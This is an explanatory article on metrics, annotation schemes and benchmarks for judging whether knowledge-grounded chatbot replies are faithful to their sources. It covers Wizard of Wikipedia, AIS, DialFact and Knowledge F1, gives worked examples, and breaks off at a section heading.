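# Measuring whether chatbot replies are faithful to their sources: metrics and benchmarks for knowledge-grounded dialogue

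## What does it mean for a chatbot's reply to be faithful to its source?

Knowledge-grounded dialogue is conversation in which a chatbot bases its informative replies on a text, such as an encyclopedia passage or a news article. A user or developer supplies the text, or a search program retrieves it, and a language model writes the reply. The text is called the source, though many papers call it "knowledge" or "evidence". A reply is faithful if the source supports everything in it. Researchers also call such a reply "attributable", "grounded" or "consistent". Content that the source does not support is a hallucination.

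Language models write hallucinations as fluently as anything else, so readers can't use fluency to spot them. Checking replies by hand is slow and expensive, so researchers have developed automatic scores. The simplest count the words that a reply shares with its source. Others use classifiers that decide whether one text follows from another, programs that generate and answer questions, or large language models as judges. Much of the foundational work dates from 2019 to 2021 and tested models that are very small by today's standards, including GPT-2, T5 and BART. Knowledge-grounded dialogue has since become common in assistants that search the web or a company's files before answering, where it is usually called retrieval-augmented generation.

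### The task

*Evaluating Attribution in Dialogue Systems* (Dziri, Rashkin and colleagues, 2021) defines the task formally. At turn n, the system receives the dialogue history H = (u₁, …, uₙ₋₁), containing every utterance so far, and the knowledge K = (k₁, …, kⱼ), made up of pieces of source text. It must produce a reply that is coherent with H and attributable to one or more pieces of K.

A reply can meet one of these conditions and fail the other. In one of their examples, the source states that New York City consists of five boroughs, which became a single city in 1898, and the user, who has never been there, wants to hear more. GPT-2 replied that New York state, with "over 46,000 large metropolitan areas", is the most populous in the country. This reply suits the conversation well enough, but nothing in the source supports it. A chatbot that recited the sentence about 1898 whatever the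 user asked would be faithful to the source but often irrelevant, and a score that measures only faithfulness would not detect the problem.

### Three datasets

Most of the research on scoring such replies goes back to Wizard of Wikipedia, a dataset that Dinan, Roller and colleagues (2018) collected at Facebook AI Research. In each conversation, two crowdworkers chat about a topic that one of them picks, such as Gouda cheese or podcasts. One, the apprentice, plays a curious learner, and the other, the wizard, plays someone who knows the subject. Before each of the wizard's turns, a simple retrieval program matches the words of the latest utterances against Wikipedia. It shows the wizard, but not the apprentice, the opening paragraphs of the best-matching articles and the first ten sentences of the topic's own article. The wizard clicks the most relevant of about 61 candidate sentences and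 then writes a reply. If nothing fits, the wizard clicks "no sentence used", which happened 6.2% of the time. The dataset holds 22,311 conversations of about nine turns each, on 1,365 topics.

The dataset is useful for measuring faithfulness because it records the sentence that the human speaker clicked on for nearly every wizard turn. Researchers can score a chatbot's reply against this sentence, the gold source. But Dinan and colleagues also told the wizards to be fun and engaging and not to parrot the sentence, and the human replies often contain more than the gold source supports.

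Two other datasets supply longer sources. *A Dataset for Document Grounded Conversations* (Zhou, Prabhumoye and Black, 2018) presents CMU-DoG, a set of 4,112 conversations about 30 films. In about half of them, both partners could read text from the film's Wikipedia article. In the rest, only one partner could read it, and that partner was told to talk the other into or out of watching the film.

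*Topical-Chat* (Gopalakrishnan, Hedayatnia et al., 2023) describes about 11,000 conversations from 2019 on eight broad topics. Both partners read material from Wikipedia, Reddit and usually the Washington Post. They sometimes read the same material and sometimes different material, and neither partner had a fixed role.

Dziri and colleagues report that the average source is 27 words long in Wizard of Wikipedia, 215 in CMU-DoG and 271 in Topical-Chat. Checking a reply against 27 words mostly means comparing two sentences, but with 271 words, someone first has to find the relevant passage. The gold source is also less certain in Topical-Chat, because the partners recorded only which section of their reading they had used. To train their models, Gopalakrishnan and colleagues picked the single sentence whose vocabulary best matched the human reply, which is a guess about what the speaker had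 in mind.

### Faithful and factual

A reply is faithful or unfaithful to its source, and it is factual or not depending on how the world is. Ji, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation*, adopt this distinction from Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020), in *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, and note that some papers use "factual" for agreement with the source, which makes the two words synonyms. All four combinations can occur:

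| Source | Reply | Faithful | Factual |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The five boroughs became a single city in 1898." | "New York's boroughs merged in 1898." | Yes | Yes |
| "The five boroughs became a single city in 1898." | "Staten Island has the fewest residents of the five." | No | Yes |
| "The five boroughs became a single city in 1898." | "New York's boroughs merged in 1920." | No | No |
| "The five boroughs became a single city in 1998." (a misprint) | "New York's boroughs merged in 1998." | Yes | No |

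Maynez and colleagues give a real example of the case in the second row. A news article about the contest for mayor of London did not give the year of the election, but a model's summary and a journalist's summary both correctly added "2016". Maynez and colleagues argue that such additions are acceptable when they are true and make a better summary. However, over 90% of the additions in their data that could not come from the article were wrong. The systems in that study are old, and the share may well be different for current models, but someone who has only the source still cannot tell a true addition from a false one.

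Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models*, separate the two questions by testing whether a reader would affirm "According to P, s", where P is the source and s is the statement. The words "According to P" let a reader accept the fourth row of the table without believing it. Rashkin and colleagues deliberately don't judge whether the statement is true, and they leave the quality of the source to other measures. Dziri and colleagues also treat a reply with unsupported content as not attributable, even if the content is true.

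### Why a conversation is harder to score than a summary

Unlike a summary, which should do little more than report its document, a conversational reply does several things at once. In one Wizard of Wikipedia conversation, the apprentice is a lifeguard, and the gold source mentions that lifeguard services in some areas also carry out mountain rescues. The wizard claims to have heard of this and asks whether it is part of the apprentice's job too. The source covers the rescues, but no document records what the wizard has heard, and the question makes no claim that could be checked.

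In *VISTA*, Lewis, Perrault and colleagues (2025) report that annotators found 888 separate claims in 227 turns from four collections of dialogue, almost four per turn. The source supported fewer than half of the claims. About a quarter were statements such as opinions and personal experiences, which no document could settle. These shares are rough because the sample deliberately included some rare cases. Even a short sentence may need splitting. "I didn't know that embroidery is a needlework technique" contains one claim about embroidery and another about the speaker. Lewis and colleagues argue that earlier claim-by-claim metrics suit dialogue poorly because they count every subjective or uncertain statement as a hallucination. *TRUE* (2022), a comparison of metrics across several kinds of text, also lists personal statements in dialogue among the problems for future work.

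Generic replies, such as "I'm not sure about that", convey no specific information, so they are neither supported nor unsupported by the source. A scheme with only those two labels has to give them one that doesn't fit.

The meaning of a reply also depends on the earlier conversation. Rashkin and colleagues give the example of a user who asks how old George Harrison was when his first solo album came out. The reply "He was 25 years old" can't be checked on its own because it doesn't say who "he" is or when he was 25. The question shows that the reply means Harrison was 25 when "Wonderwall Music" came out. A source that gives his date of birth and the album's release date supports this, though checking it takes a little arithmetic. A score that compares only the reply and the source leaves out the question needed to interpret the reply.

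Many different replies can be acceptable at the same point in a conversation. When an apprentice in Wizard of Wikipedia said they loved gelato, the wizard brought up bacon ice cream, but dozens of other answers would have worked as well. Ji and colleagues call this one-to-many mapping, and it is why many faithfulness metrics compare the reply with the source instead of with what the human speaker wrote. They add that unsupported content is more acceptable in dialogue than in summarisation, since users want to be engaged as well as informed. How much more acceptable is a matter of taste, so no faithfulness formula can determine it.

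### Metrics, and benchmarks that test them

A metric takes a reply and its source and returns a number or a label. A benchmark for metrics is a collection of replies that people have already labelled, used to check how often a metric is right. Testing a metric this way is called meta-evaluation. Honovich, Choshen and colleagues (2021) provide both in *Q²*. They introduced the Q² metric and, to test it, had people label chatbot replies from Wizard of Wikipedia as consistent or inconsistent with the source. BEGIN, built by Dziri and colleagues, is only a benchmark, with about 12,000 labelled replies.

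Dinan and colleagues also describe Wizard of Wikipedia as a benchmark, but they meant a test of chatbots. BEGIN tests metrics, so a high score on it is evidence that a metric works well, rather than a chatbot.

### The statistics

**Precision, recall and F1.** Suppose that 16 of 100 replies are unfaithful. A metric flags ten replies, and eight of those really are unfaithful. Its precision is 8/10 = 0.80, the share of its flags that are correct, and its recall is 8/16 = 0.50, the share of the unfaithful replies that it found. F1 combines the two:

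F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2 × 0.80 × 0.50 / 1.30 ≈ 0.62

An ordinary average of precision and recall would be too high for a metric that flags every reply. Flagging all 100 replies gives a recall of 1 and a precision of 0.16, which average 0.58, but F1 is only 0.28.

The same formula works on words. If a reply has six words, its source has ten, and they share four, then precision is 4/6, recall is 4/10 and F1 is 0.50. Dinan and colleagues used word-level F1 to compare their models' replies with those of the human wizards. Even when given the gold source, their best model scored only 35.5 out of 100, partly because the model was weak and partly, no doubt, because there are many ways to say something sensible.

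**Inter-annotator agreement.** Human labels are the yardstick for every metric, so it matters whether people agree on them. Raw agreement flatters them, since two people who guess will agree some of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. If two annotators agree on 80 of 100 replies, and each calls half of the replies faithful, chance alone would give 50% agreement, and

kappa = (0.80 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.60

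If each annotator instead calls 95 replies faithful, and they never mark the same reply as unfaithful, they agree on 90 of the 100. Chance alone would give 90.5% agreement, so kappa is slightly below zero. Krippendorff's alpha also corrects for chance, and it can handle more than two annotators and missing labels. On both scales, 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Gopalakrishnan and colleagues report a kappa of 0.83 on whether a reply is comprehensible and 0.29 on whether it is interesting, and Dziri and colleagues report an alpha of 0.7 for the labels in BEGIN.

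**ROC AUC.** Many metrics return a score between 0 and 1, and the user must choose the threshold above which a reply counts as faithful. ROC AUC evaluates these metrics without a threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen faithful reply scores above a randomly chosen unfaithful one. If two faithful replies score 0.9 and 0.4, and three unfaithful ones score 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2, the faithful reply scores higher in five of the six possible pairs (all but 0.4 against 0.6), so the ROC AUC is 5/6, or 83%. Random scoring would average 50%. *BUMP* (2022), a benchmark for metrics of summaries, uses ROC AUC because it needs no threshold, and *TRUE* recommends it over correlation with human scores because it is easier to interpret.

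Using a metric to classify replies as faithful or unfaithful requires choosing a threshold, and a high ROC AUC does not guarantee accurate classification at that threshold. Suppose a metric gives two faithful replies scores of 0.9 and 0.8, and three unfaithful replies scores of 0.7, 0.65 and 0.6. Its ROC AUC is 100%, but with a threshold of 0.5 it passes all five replies and is right about only two. *Schroedinger's Threshold* (2024) is about this gap between ROC AUC and accuracy.

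The choice of statistic can also change which metric looks best. *BUMP* contains pairs of summaries, one faithful and one with an error, and one of its tests measures how often a metric gives the erroneous summary the lower score. Q² did worse than plain word overlap on that test, but the metrics ranked differently by ROC AUC.

**Reply level and system level.** One can ask a metric to judge single replies, or one can average its scores over many replies and use the averages to rank chatbots. Success at the second does not imply success at the first. Take two chatbots with three replies each:

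| Chatbot | Scores of its faithful replies | Scores of its unfaithful replies | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50, 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.63 |
| B | 0.20 | 0.40, 0.45 | 0.35 |

Chatbot A is faithful in two of its three replies and chatbot B in one of three, and the metric's average scores rank them correctly. But when each faithful reply is compared with each unfaithful one, the faithful reply scores higher in only four of the nine pairs, a ROC AUC of 44%, which is worse than chance. The metric might be good enough for a developer choosing which of two chatbots to release, but it would be no use for catching an unfaithful reply before the user reads it. System-level results also tend to rest on very few data points. A metric that scores at random has a one in two chance of ranking two chatbots correctly and a one in 24 chance of ranking four correctly.

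## How do people judge whether a reply is supported?

In 2021, four research teams published human labels for whether a text supports the replies in Wizard of Wikipedia conversations. The teams gave their annotators different rules, so a reply that one team counted as a hallucination could count as faithful for another. A metric's results therefore depend partly on which rules the annotators followed.

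### Attributable to Identified Sources

Rashkin and colleagues call their protocol Attributable to Identified Sources, or AIS. Annotators answer two yes-or-no questions about each reply, one after the other.

The first question is "Is all of the information relayed by the system response interpretable to you?" Annotators answer it after seeing the conversation and the reply, but not the source. They answer no if the reply is garbled or too vague to understand. In an example from the instructions, a user asks how many NBA championships Michael Jordan won, and the system replies "it is the best team in the NBA". It is unclear what "it" refers to, so the annotator answers no and skips the second question. Rashkin and colleagues found that they had to hide the source at this stage to keep annotators strict. People are used to working out what a speaker means, so if they can see the source, they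 may use it to fill a gap in the reply without noticing.

Annotators then see the source and decide whether it supports all of the information in the reply. They first work out what the reply means in the conversation, and then apply the "according to" test. If the reply misrepresents the source in any detail, the whole reply fails. For example, a source that dates the opening of the New York subway to 1904 doesn't support "late 1904". Annotators must also ignore whether the reply is relevant. One user asked when the British Invasion of pop music took place, and the model listed the bands at its forefront. Annotators passed this reply because the source listed the same bands.

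Annotators can also flag an item as impossible to judge, for example if the text is corrupted or the source's subject is unclear.

Nine full-time annotators in Hyderabad rated the replies. Five of them rated each reply, and the majority rating was used. In a pilot round they justified every rating in writing, and Rashkin and colleagues used the justifications to correct misunderstandings and revise the instructions. Rating a conversational item took 375 seconds on average in the pilot and 73 seconds by the end, though much of the drop came from no longer writing justifications.

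Rashkin and colleagues checked the protocol by comparing models that could read the source with models that couldn't, using QReCC, a collection of question-and-answer conversations. When T5 models trained on QReCC had the source, annotators rated 87 to 88% of their interpretable replies as attributable, compared with 22 to 25% without it. The ratings therefore do respond to whether the source supports a reply.

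The Wizard of Wikipedia sample contained 200 replies from each system and 200 from the human wizards. To avoid small talk, it included only replies that directly followed a question from the other speaker.

| Who wrote the replies | Attributable, as a share of interpretable replies |
|---|---|
| T5 with controls for faithfulness | 92.4% |
| dodecaDialogue, a model trained on many dialogue tasks | 60.1% |
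| T5 without the controls | 39.8% |
| The original model of Dinan and colleagues | 19.8% |
| Human wizards | 15.6% |

Replies written by humans ranked last. In one conversation, an apprentice from Kentucky asked whether the wizard had ever been there. The wizard answered that their parents were from Kentucky and that they had visited a few times. This was a good answer, but annotators judged it unsupported because the source only described where the state is. The top model was trained to stay close to the source and avoid the first person, so some of its lead may come from avoiding personal statements.

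Agreement on the second question was fairly high, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.79 for Wizard of Wikipedia and 0.76 for QReCC. On the first question, alpha was 0.91 for QReCC but only 0.60 for Wizard of Wikipedia, even though pairs of annotators gave the same answer 93% of the time. Nearly all Wizard of Wikipedia replies were interpretable, so chance alone would account for most of that agreement.

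### The Q² labels

Honovich and colleagues tested their metric on replies that three of them had labelled themselves. The three read replies from two models, dodecaDialogue and Dinan and colleagues' MemNet, until they had 150 unfaithful and 150 faithful replies from each. They skipped faithful replies that were pure small talk, such as "Hi, how are you?". For the unfaithful replies, they chose challenging cases in which the text seemed clear and coherent. One reply called coffee "very acidic" where the source had "slightly acidic". Another reversed the source's account that Italian cuisine influenced French cuisine.

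The three annotators then labelled the other system's reply at each of the same points in the conversations, which brought the total to 1,088 replies in 544 contexts. They marked 34% of dodecaDialogue's replies and 50% of MemNet's as inconsistent with the source. These shares aren't hallucination rates, because the annotators had first deliberately collected equal numbers of faithful and unfaithful replies.

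The labels cover whole replies, like those in AIS, but Honovich and colleagues treat personal remarks differently. In a conversation about the colour purple, dodecaDialogue replied, "purple is my favorite color. it's between red and blue." The researchers consider this reply faithful to its source, which places purple between blue and red, although an encyclopedia can't confirm anyone's favourite colour. When their metric gave the reply a lower score because of the first sentence, they counted that as an error in the metric.

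### DialFact's labels

*DialFact* (Gupta, Wu and colleagues, 2021) contains 22,245 labelled replies, called claims. Crowdworkers wrote about half of them, and programs produced the rest, for example by negating a sentence, swapping one name for another, or giving a language model the wrong evidence to write from.

To label a claim, a worker first decides whether it contains at least one fact that Wikipedia could confirm or refute. The worker then picks out the relevant evidence from a list of sentences, and searches Wikipedia for more if the list isn't enough to decide. Finally, the worker labels the claim as supported, refuted or "not enough information". In one example, a user with family in Ireland asks whether the other speaker has ever been there, and the evidence is that Ireland is an island in the North Atlantic.

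| Reply | Contains a checkable fact | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Hasn't been, but wants to go | No | Not enough information |
| Hasn't been, and thinks it is an island in the North Atlantic | Yes | Supported |
| Hasn't been, and thinks it is in the North Pacific | Yes | Refuted |
| Hasn't been, but has heard that it is Europe's most popular tourist location | Yes | Not enough information |

The first and last replies get the same label, although one makes no claim about Ireland and the other makes a claim that the evidence can't settle. When a worker ticks "Fully Personal or Generic", the interface automatically fills in "not enough information". In the test set, 1,389 of the 3,935 claims with that label are personal or generic. Anyone who treats the label as a sign of hallucination is therefore counting many replies that assert no checkable fact.

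This still matters because researchers continue to use the dataset. *BiCon-Gate* (2026), which presents a method for rewriting chatty claims in plainer language before checking them, reports its verification scores on DialFact's full test set, including the personal replies. The paper also reports that 42% of the claims contain at least one pronoun, so a worker often needs the earlier conversation to know what a claim is about.

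The search step also changes what the labels measure. In AIS, a reply has to follow from the one source the annotator sees, but a DialFact worker can use any Wikipedia page. DialFact's labels are therefore closer to fact-checking than to a test of faithfulness, though workers still check replies against a text.

People find it hard to distinguish claims that the evidence refutes from claims that it leaves unsettled. The distinction would be useful, since a reply that contradicts its source is usually worse than one that goes beyond it. One generated reply traced the Japanese language to prehistoric times when "many cultures spoke to one another", and the evidence was that little is known of the language's prehistory. Workers labelled the reply "refuted", but a reader could just as well say that the evidence leaves the question open. Gupta and colleagues report that workers often confused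 the two labels. In a pilot for BEGIN, Dziri and colleagues tried separate labels for contradictions, unsupported additions and off-topic replies, but gave them up because the boundaries were too hard to define.

### The same reply under different rules

In one conversation about stamp collecting, a chatbot claimed never to have heard of stamps, "but I do know that the word 'philately' refers to the study of stamps". The source defines philately this way, so it supports the second half of the reply, but it can't support the chatbot's claim about itself.

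*TRUE* uses this reply as an example of a problem for automatic metrics. Its definition of factual information excludes personal and social statements, so annotators should ignore the remark about never having heard of stamps and judge the reply faithful. But BEGIN's instructions count "personal stories/opinions" as unsupported information, and a single unsupported part is enough to fail the reply. An AIS annotator would also reject it, because "according to the document, I've never heard of stamps" is plainly wrong. A DialFact worker would probably accept it, because Gupta and colleagues label a similar reply "supported". In that reply, the speaker claims to have listened to a band with Dave Grohl in it and adds that it wasn't one of his best, but the evidence confirms only that Grohl was in the band.

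Even BEGIN's rule leaves room for judgement. Dziri and colleagues present as fully attributable a reply that begins "Oh yes, I know that the singer was raised in Compton". Taken literally, "I know" is also a statement about the speaker, which no source could support. Annotators evidently accepted it as a turn of phrase, but the instructions don't specify where a turn of phrase ends and a personal story begins.

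The schemes also differ in how they treat true facts that are missing from the source. In a QReCC conversation, a user asked which musical "You'll Never Walk Alone" comes from. The human answer named *Carousel* and dated it to 1945. The date is correct, but the passage didn't contain it, so the AIS annotators marked the answer as not attributable. BEGIN and *TRUE* are equally strict, and so are the Q² labels if they are read as measuring consistency with the given source. Under DialFact's rules, however, a worker who looked up the musical on Wikipedia could add the missing sentence and mark the claim as supported.

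Only BEGIN gives generic replies their own label. Dziri and colleagues added it because they think it is better for a chatbot to admit ignorance than to make something up. AIS has no rule for such replies, and Rashkin and colleagues note that they didn't examine AIS on small talk. Honovich and colleagues seem to regard small talk as faithful, since they call replies that contained only small talk "factually consistent" when they describe skipping them. *TRUE* also leaves small talk out of its definition of factual information, but when it converts the labels of an early version of BEGIN into two classes, it counts generic replies as inconsistent.

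| Scheme | Supported fact plus a personal remark | True fact that is not in the source | Generic reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIS | Not attributable | Not attributable | No rule |
| BEGIN | Not attributable | Not attributable | Generic |
| Q² labels | Consistent | Inconsistent | Consistent, but mostly skipped |
| DialFact | Supported | Supported if a worker finds it in Wikipedia | Not enough information |
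| *TRUE* | Consistent | Inconsistent | Outside its definition, but inconsistent in the BEGIN data |

These differences can greatly change a chatbot's hallucination rate. Suppose a chatbot produces 100 replies. Forty simply restate the source, and 25 restate it and add a personal remark. Ten contain a true fact that is in Wikipedia but not in the source, ten contain a false claim, and 15 are generic. The hallucination rate is 45% under BEGIN's rules, which count unattributable replies, and 20% under the rules behind the Q² labels, which count inconsistent ones. If DialFact's workers find all ten of the true facts, the rate is 10%, because only the ten replies with false claims remain as factual claims without support.

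Each of these rules can be reasonable, depending on what the chatbot is for. A developer of a medical assistant may want to know about every statement that the source doesn't support, while a developer of a companion chatbot has little reason to penalise remarks about favourite colours. But comparing rates from two papers without checking their rules can be misleading. Lewis and colleagues avoid part of this problem in their 2025 annotation by splitting replies into separate claims, so the remark about stamps and the definition of philately could each have its own label.

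### What high agreement establishes

Honovich and colleagues tested their labels by having all three annotators judge the same 100 replies. Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two annotators, was 0.853, the highest agreement on faithfulness among the four datasets. If the 100 replies had the same mix of labels as the whole dataset, all three annotators agreed on about 89 and split two to one on about 11.

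*TRUE* notes that the dataset has one annotator per reply. At that rate of disagreement, a single annotator would differ from the majority of the three on about four replies in 100, or roughly 40 in the dataset. This noise is small, but it limits how closely any metric could match the labels.

But the three annotators had also designed the task. They presumably discussed what they meant by "consistent", and they may have resolved many doubtful cases the same way for reasons that the written instructions don't record. Their high agreement shows that they shared a definition, but not that strangers would reach the same labels from the instructions alone, or that the definition is right for a given purpose.

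Agreement also depends on which replies people judge. Honovich and colleagues left out faithful small talk, which removed many of the replies that other teams found hard to classify and so probably raised agreement. But they also favored challenging unfaithful replies, which may have lowered it, so the net effect is unclear.

In DialFact, Krippendorff's alpha for the three labels was 0.68 on claims that people wrote and 0.58 on claims that programs generated. Gupta and colleagues picked the generated claims partly because existing fact-checking models made uncertain predictions about them. They also dropped about 7% of the written claims because later workers did not confirm the label the writer intended. Some of the gap in agreement may therefore come from how the claims were selected.

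Agreement was even lower, at 0.49, on whether a claim contained a checkable fact at all. Gupta and colleagues give the example "Guns N' Roses was the greatest rock band of all time", which some workers took as an opinion and others as a factual claim. The disagreement made little difference here, because workers on both sides usually chose "not enough information". It would also make little difference under AIS or BEGIN, since both reject unsupported opinions. It matters most in a scheme that ignores opinions but penalises unsupported facts, as *TRUE* does, because the verdict can then depend on whether the reader sees the claim as opinion or fact.

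Rashkin and colleagues compared their trained annotators with experts, who were two of the paper's authors. The experts rated 50 QReCC replies separately, then discussed them to reach a consensus. On whether the source supported the reply, agreement (alpha) was 0.76 among the trained annotators but 0.54 between them and the experts. The experts tended to be harsher. Most disagreements involved names, such as a reply that gave a person's full name where the source used only a surname. The annotators assumed both names meant the same person, but the experts didn't think the source had established this.

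Neither group is obviously right about surnames. The instructions tell annotators not to assume anything beyond what the text conveys, which favours the experts, but an ordinary reader would rarely doubt that "Adams" in a passage about John Adams refers to him. The figure of 0.54 is imprecise because it comes from only 50 replies, and Rashkin and colleagues made no such comparison for Wizard of Wikipedia. The comparison does show that annotators can agree well with each other and still be consistently more lenient than someone else who follows the same instructions.

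How much annotators' leniency matters depends on how their labels are used. If annotators are equally lenient towards every chatbot, the ranking of the chatbots stays the same, and Rashkin and colleagues argue that internal consistency is what matters for ranking. But lenient labels will understate the share of a chatbot's replies that are unsupported, and will bias any classifier trained on them.

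A majority vote also hides how close the vote was. A QReCC user asked about awards won by Ann Veneman, a former US official, and the reply named one. The source listed the same award but referred to its winner only as "she" and "Veneman". Three of five annotators marked the reply as not attributable. In another conversation, a model that couldn't see the source repeated an earlier answer about the band The Verve almost word for word, and all five annotators rejected the reply. Both replies have the same final label, but a metric that accepted the first would agree with two of the five annotators, while a metric that accepted the second would agree with none. Rashkin and colleagues suggest that researchers who use AIS might separate unanimous cases from ambiguous ones.

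## How does Knowledge F1 work, and what can fool it?

Knowledge F1 (KF1) measures how many words a reply shares with the gold source. *Wizard of Wikipedia* (Dinan, Roller and colleagues, 2018) used an earlier, cruder score of the same kind, called Wiki F1. It measured the word overlap between what a speaker wrote in a conversation and the first ten sentences of the topic's Wikipedia article, as a rough proxy for how much knowledge the speaker displayed.

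On topics that also occurred in the training data, people chatting without access to Wikipedia scored about 11, a model that could read Wikipedia and write its own replies scored 30, and the human wizards in the dataset scored 43. The score of 11 doesn't necessarily show ignorance, because Dinan and colleagues noticed that these people often used the topic as an icebreaker and moved on to small talk. A speaker can also raise the score without having read the source. The dataset's apprentices scored 23 although they couldn't see the articles, probably because they picked up words from what the wizard had just told them.

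Dinan and colleagues warn in a footnote that a model could display knowledge by copying parts of Wikipedia. Their model tended to copy long fragments and sometimes got a date, a name or a word wrong.

### The formula

Shuster, Poff and colleagues (2021), in *Retrieval Augmentation Reduces Hallucination in Conversation*, narrowed the comparison to the gold source.

Let r be the reply and s the gold source, with |r| and |s| words. Let c_r(w) and c_s(w) be the number of times the word w occurs in each. Then

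shared = Σ_w min(c_r(w), c_s(w))

precision = shared / |r|

recall = shared / |s|

KF1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2 × shared / (|r| + |s|)

The metric takes the smaller of the two counts, so a reply gains nothing by repeating a word more often than the source does. Papers usually average the score over all replies and multiply it by 100.

Knowledge F1 needs no trained model, takes very little computation and always gives the same score for the same two texts. Swapping the reply and the source doesn't change the score.

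### A fully supported reply that scores 0.45

Dziri and colleagues count the reply beginning "Oh yes, I know" as fully attributable. It says that the rapper Kendrick Lamar grew up in Compton, California, and began his music career in his teens. The source contains both facts, along with his stage name, a mix-tape and a record deal.

Shuster and colleagues don't specify how they split text into words. A common convention is to lowercase everything, drop punctuation and the articles "a", "an" and "the", and count a hyphenated word as one. The reply then has 19 words and the source has 34.

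| Where the words occur | Words | Number |
|---|---|---|
| In both | and, as, california, career, compton, his, in, musical, on, raised, teenager, that | 12 |
| Only in the reply | i, know, oh, singer, started, was, yes | 7 |
| Only in the source | attention, dawg, embarked, entertainment, garnered, his (a second time), indie, k-dot, label, lamar, led, local, mix-tape, name, record, releasing, signing, stage, to, top, under, with | 22 |

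Precision is 12/19 = 0.63, recall is 12/34 = 0.35, and KF1 is 24/53 = 0.45. The reply loses precision because it opens conversationally and uses "started" where the source has "embarked". It loses recall because it doesn't mention the mix-tape or the record deal, though leaving them out doesn't make its claims any less supported. An even shorter reply, "He was raised in Compton, California", would score only 0.20, although it is just as faithful.

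Half of the 12 shared words are common ones such as "in" and "on". The word "that" matches by accident, because in the reply it introduces what the speaker knows and in the source it introduces what the mix-tape achieved.

The score also depends on how the code splits words and whether it removes articles. Keeping the articles raises the score to 0.48, and counting hyphenated words as two lowers it to 0.44. Many published differences between chatbots are smaller than these changes, so comparing KF1 scores from papers that used different code is risky.

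If a chatbot copies the whole source but changes "Compton" to "Oakland", its reply shares 33 of 34 words with the source and scores 0.97, more than twice the faithful reply's score.

### Reversals, negations and paraphrases

The "Oakland" reply is invented, but real systems make similar mistakes. Honovich and colleagues found a reply in which dodecaDialogue reversed a claim from its source, "During that time, French cuisine was heavily influenced by Italian cuisine". The first reply in the table is dodecaDialogue's, and the other three are invented for comparison.

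| Reply | Faithful | Precision | Recall | KF1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "in that time italian cuisine was influenced by french cuisine" | No | 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.86 |
| "in that time french cuisine was influenced by italian cuisine" | Yes | 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.86 |
| "During that time, French cuisine was not heavily influenced by Italian cuisine" | No | 0.92 | 1.00 | 0.96 |
| "Italian cooking shaped French food a lot back then" | Yes | 0.25 | 0.18 | 0.21 |

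The first two replies contain the same words, so any metric that ignores word order must give them the same score. The third reply contradicts the source with a single added word, yet scores highest. The last reply fairly restates the source but shares only the words "Italian" and "French" with it.

No threshold can sort these four replies correctly. One low enough to accept the paraphrase would also accept the reversal and the negation, and one high enough to reject the negation would reject all four. KF1 can still be useful if such cases are rare, or about equally common in the chatbots being compared. But it favours chatbots that copy over those that rephrase. Using their benchmark, Dziri and colleagues later showed on thousands of replies that more sophisticated metrics favour copying too.

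### Rare F1

Shuster and colleagues also proposed a second score, Rare F1, because a reply can gain overlap from common words alone. They collected all the human messages in a dataset and treated a word as rare if it falls in the lower half of the cumulative frequency distribution. In other words, one lists the words from most to least common and goes down the list until the words passed account for half of all the text. Everything further down is rare. The score is then

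Rare F1 = 2 × shared rare words / (rare words in the reply + rare words in the human reply)

Rare F1 compares the chatbot's reply with what the human speaker wrote, whereas KF1 compares it with the source. Researchers can therefore compute Rare F1 for datasets that don't record a gold source. But human replies are often unfaithful to their sources, so Rare F1 is a worse measure of faithfulness than KF1.

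Ignoring common words would stop "in" and "that" from inflating the score in the Kendrick Lamar example. It wouldn't help with the reversed claim about cuisine, because the reversal keeps the rare words too.

### What the scores looked like in 2021

Shuster and colleagues used both scores to test whether chatbots make better use of knowledge when they can look things up. They trained BART, a language model with 400 million parameters, to reply in three settings: with no source, with five passages retrieved from the whole of Wikipedia, and with the gold source. They also scored two imaginary chatbots, one that always repeats the gold source and one that always repeats the human reply.

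| Reply | KF1, Wizard of Wikipedia | Rare F1, Wizard of Wikipedia | KF1, CMU-DoG | Rare F1, CMU-DoG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy of the gold source | 100 | 39.5 | 100 | 2.6 |
| BART given the gold source | 61.2 | 40.1 | 8.6 | 7.7 |
| BART with retrieval | 26.0 | 17.8 | 8.2 | 7.1 |
| BART without a source | 17.7 | 14.8 | 6.6 | 7.8 |
| Copy of the human reply | 35.9 | 100 | 5.2 | 100 |

On Wizard of Wikipedia, retrieval raised KF1 from 17.7 to 26.0, while ordinary F1, which measures overlap with the human reply, rose only from 21.0 to 22.5. Shuster and colleagues concluded that the gain came from knowledge and that the models were using it appropriately. The much larger rise in KF1 supports the first conclusion. It doesn't establish the second, because a reply that reused the source's words but reversed their meaning would have raised KF1 just as much.

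The 17.7 for a model without a source is a useful baseline, because the model had no text to be faithful to and still reached about half the score of the human replies. The overlap presumably came from common words, words already in the conversation, and facts the model had memorised in training.

The human replies scored 35.9, while the model given the same sentences scored 61.2. Part of this gap comes from the wizards' unsupported additions, and part must be a penalty for rewording. KF1 doesn't show how large each part is.

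On CMU-DoG, the human replies scored 5.2, lower than the 6.6 of a model with no source. All the scores there are low in large part because the replies are much shorter than the sources. Even if every word of an n-word reply comes from a longer source of m words, its KF1 can't exceed 2n/(n + m). A ten-word reply to CMU-DoG's average source of 215 words can score at most 0.09, and a five-word reply at most 0.05. For Wizard of Wikipedia, where the average source is 27 words, the limit for a ten-word reply is 0.54.

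This may also be why the model outscored the humans, if people chatting about a film wrote short replies and the model wrote longer ones. Whatever the reason, the higher score doesn't show that a model without the source is more faithful to it than people who were reading it. Giving BART the gold passage raised its score by only two points, and we can't tell from KF1 alone whether BART ignored the passage or used it in a way that hardly affects the score.

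Rare F1 did not help on CMU-DoG, where it was slightly higher without a source than with one. Shuster and colleagues note some correlation between the two scores, but only for Wizard of Wikipedia.

### A reply based on the wrong passage

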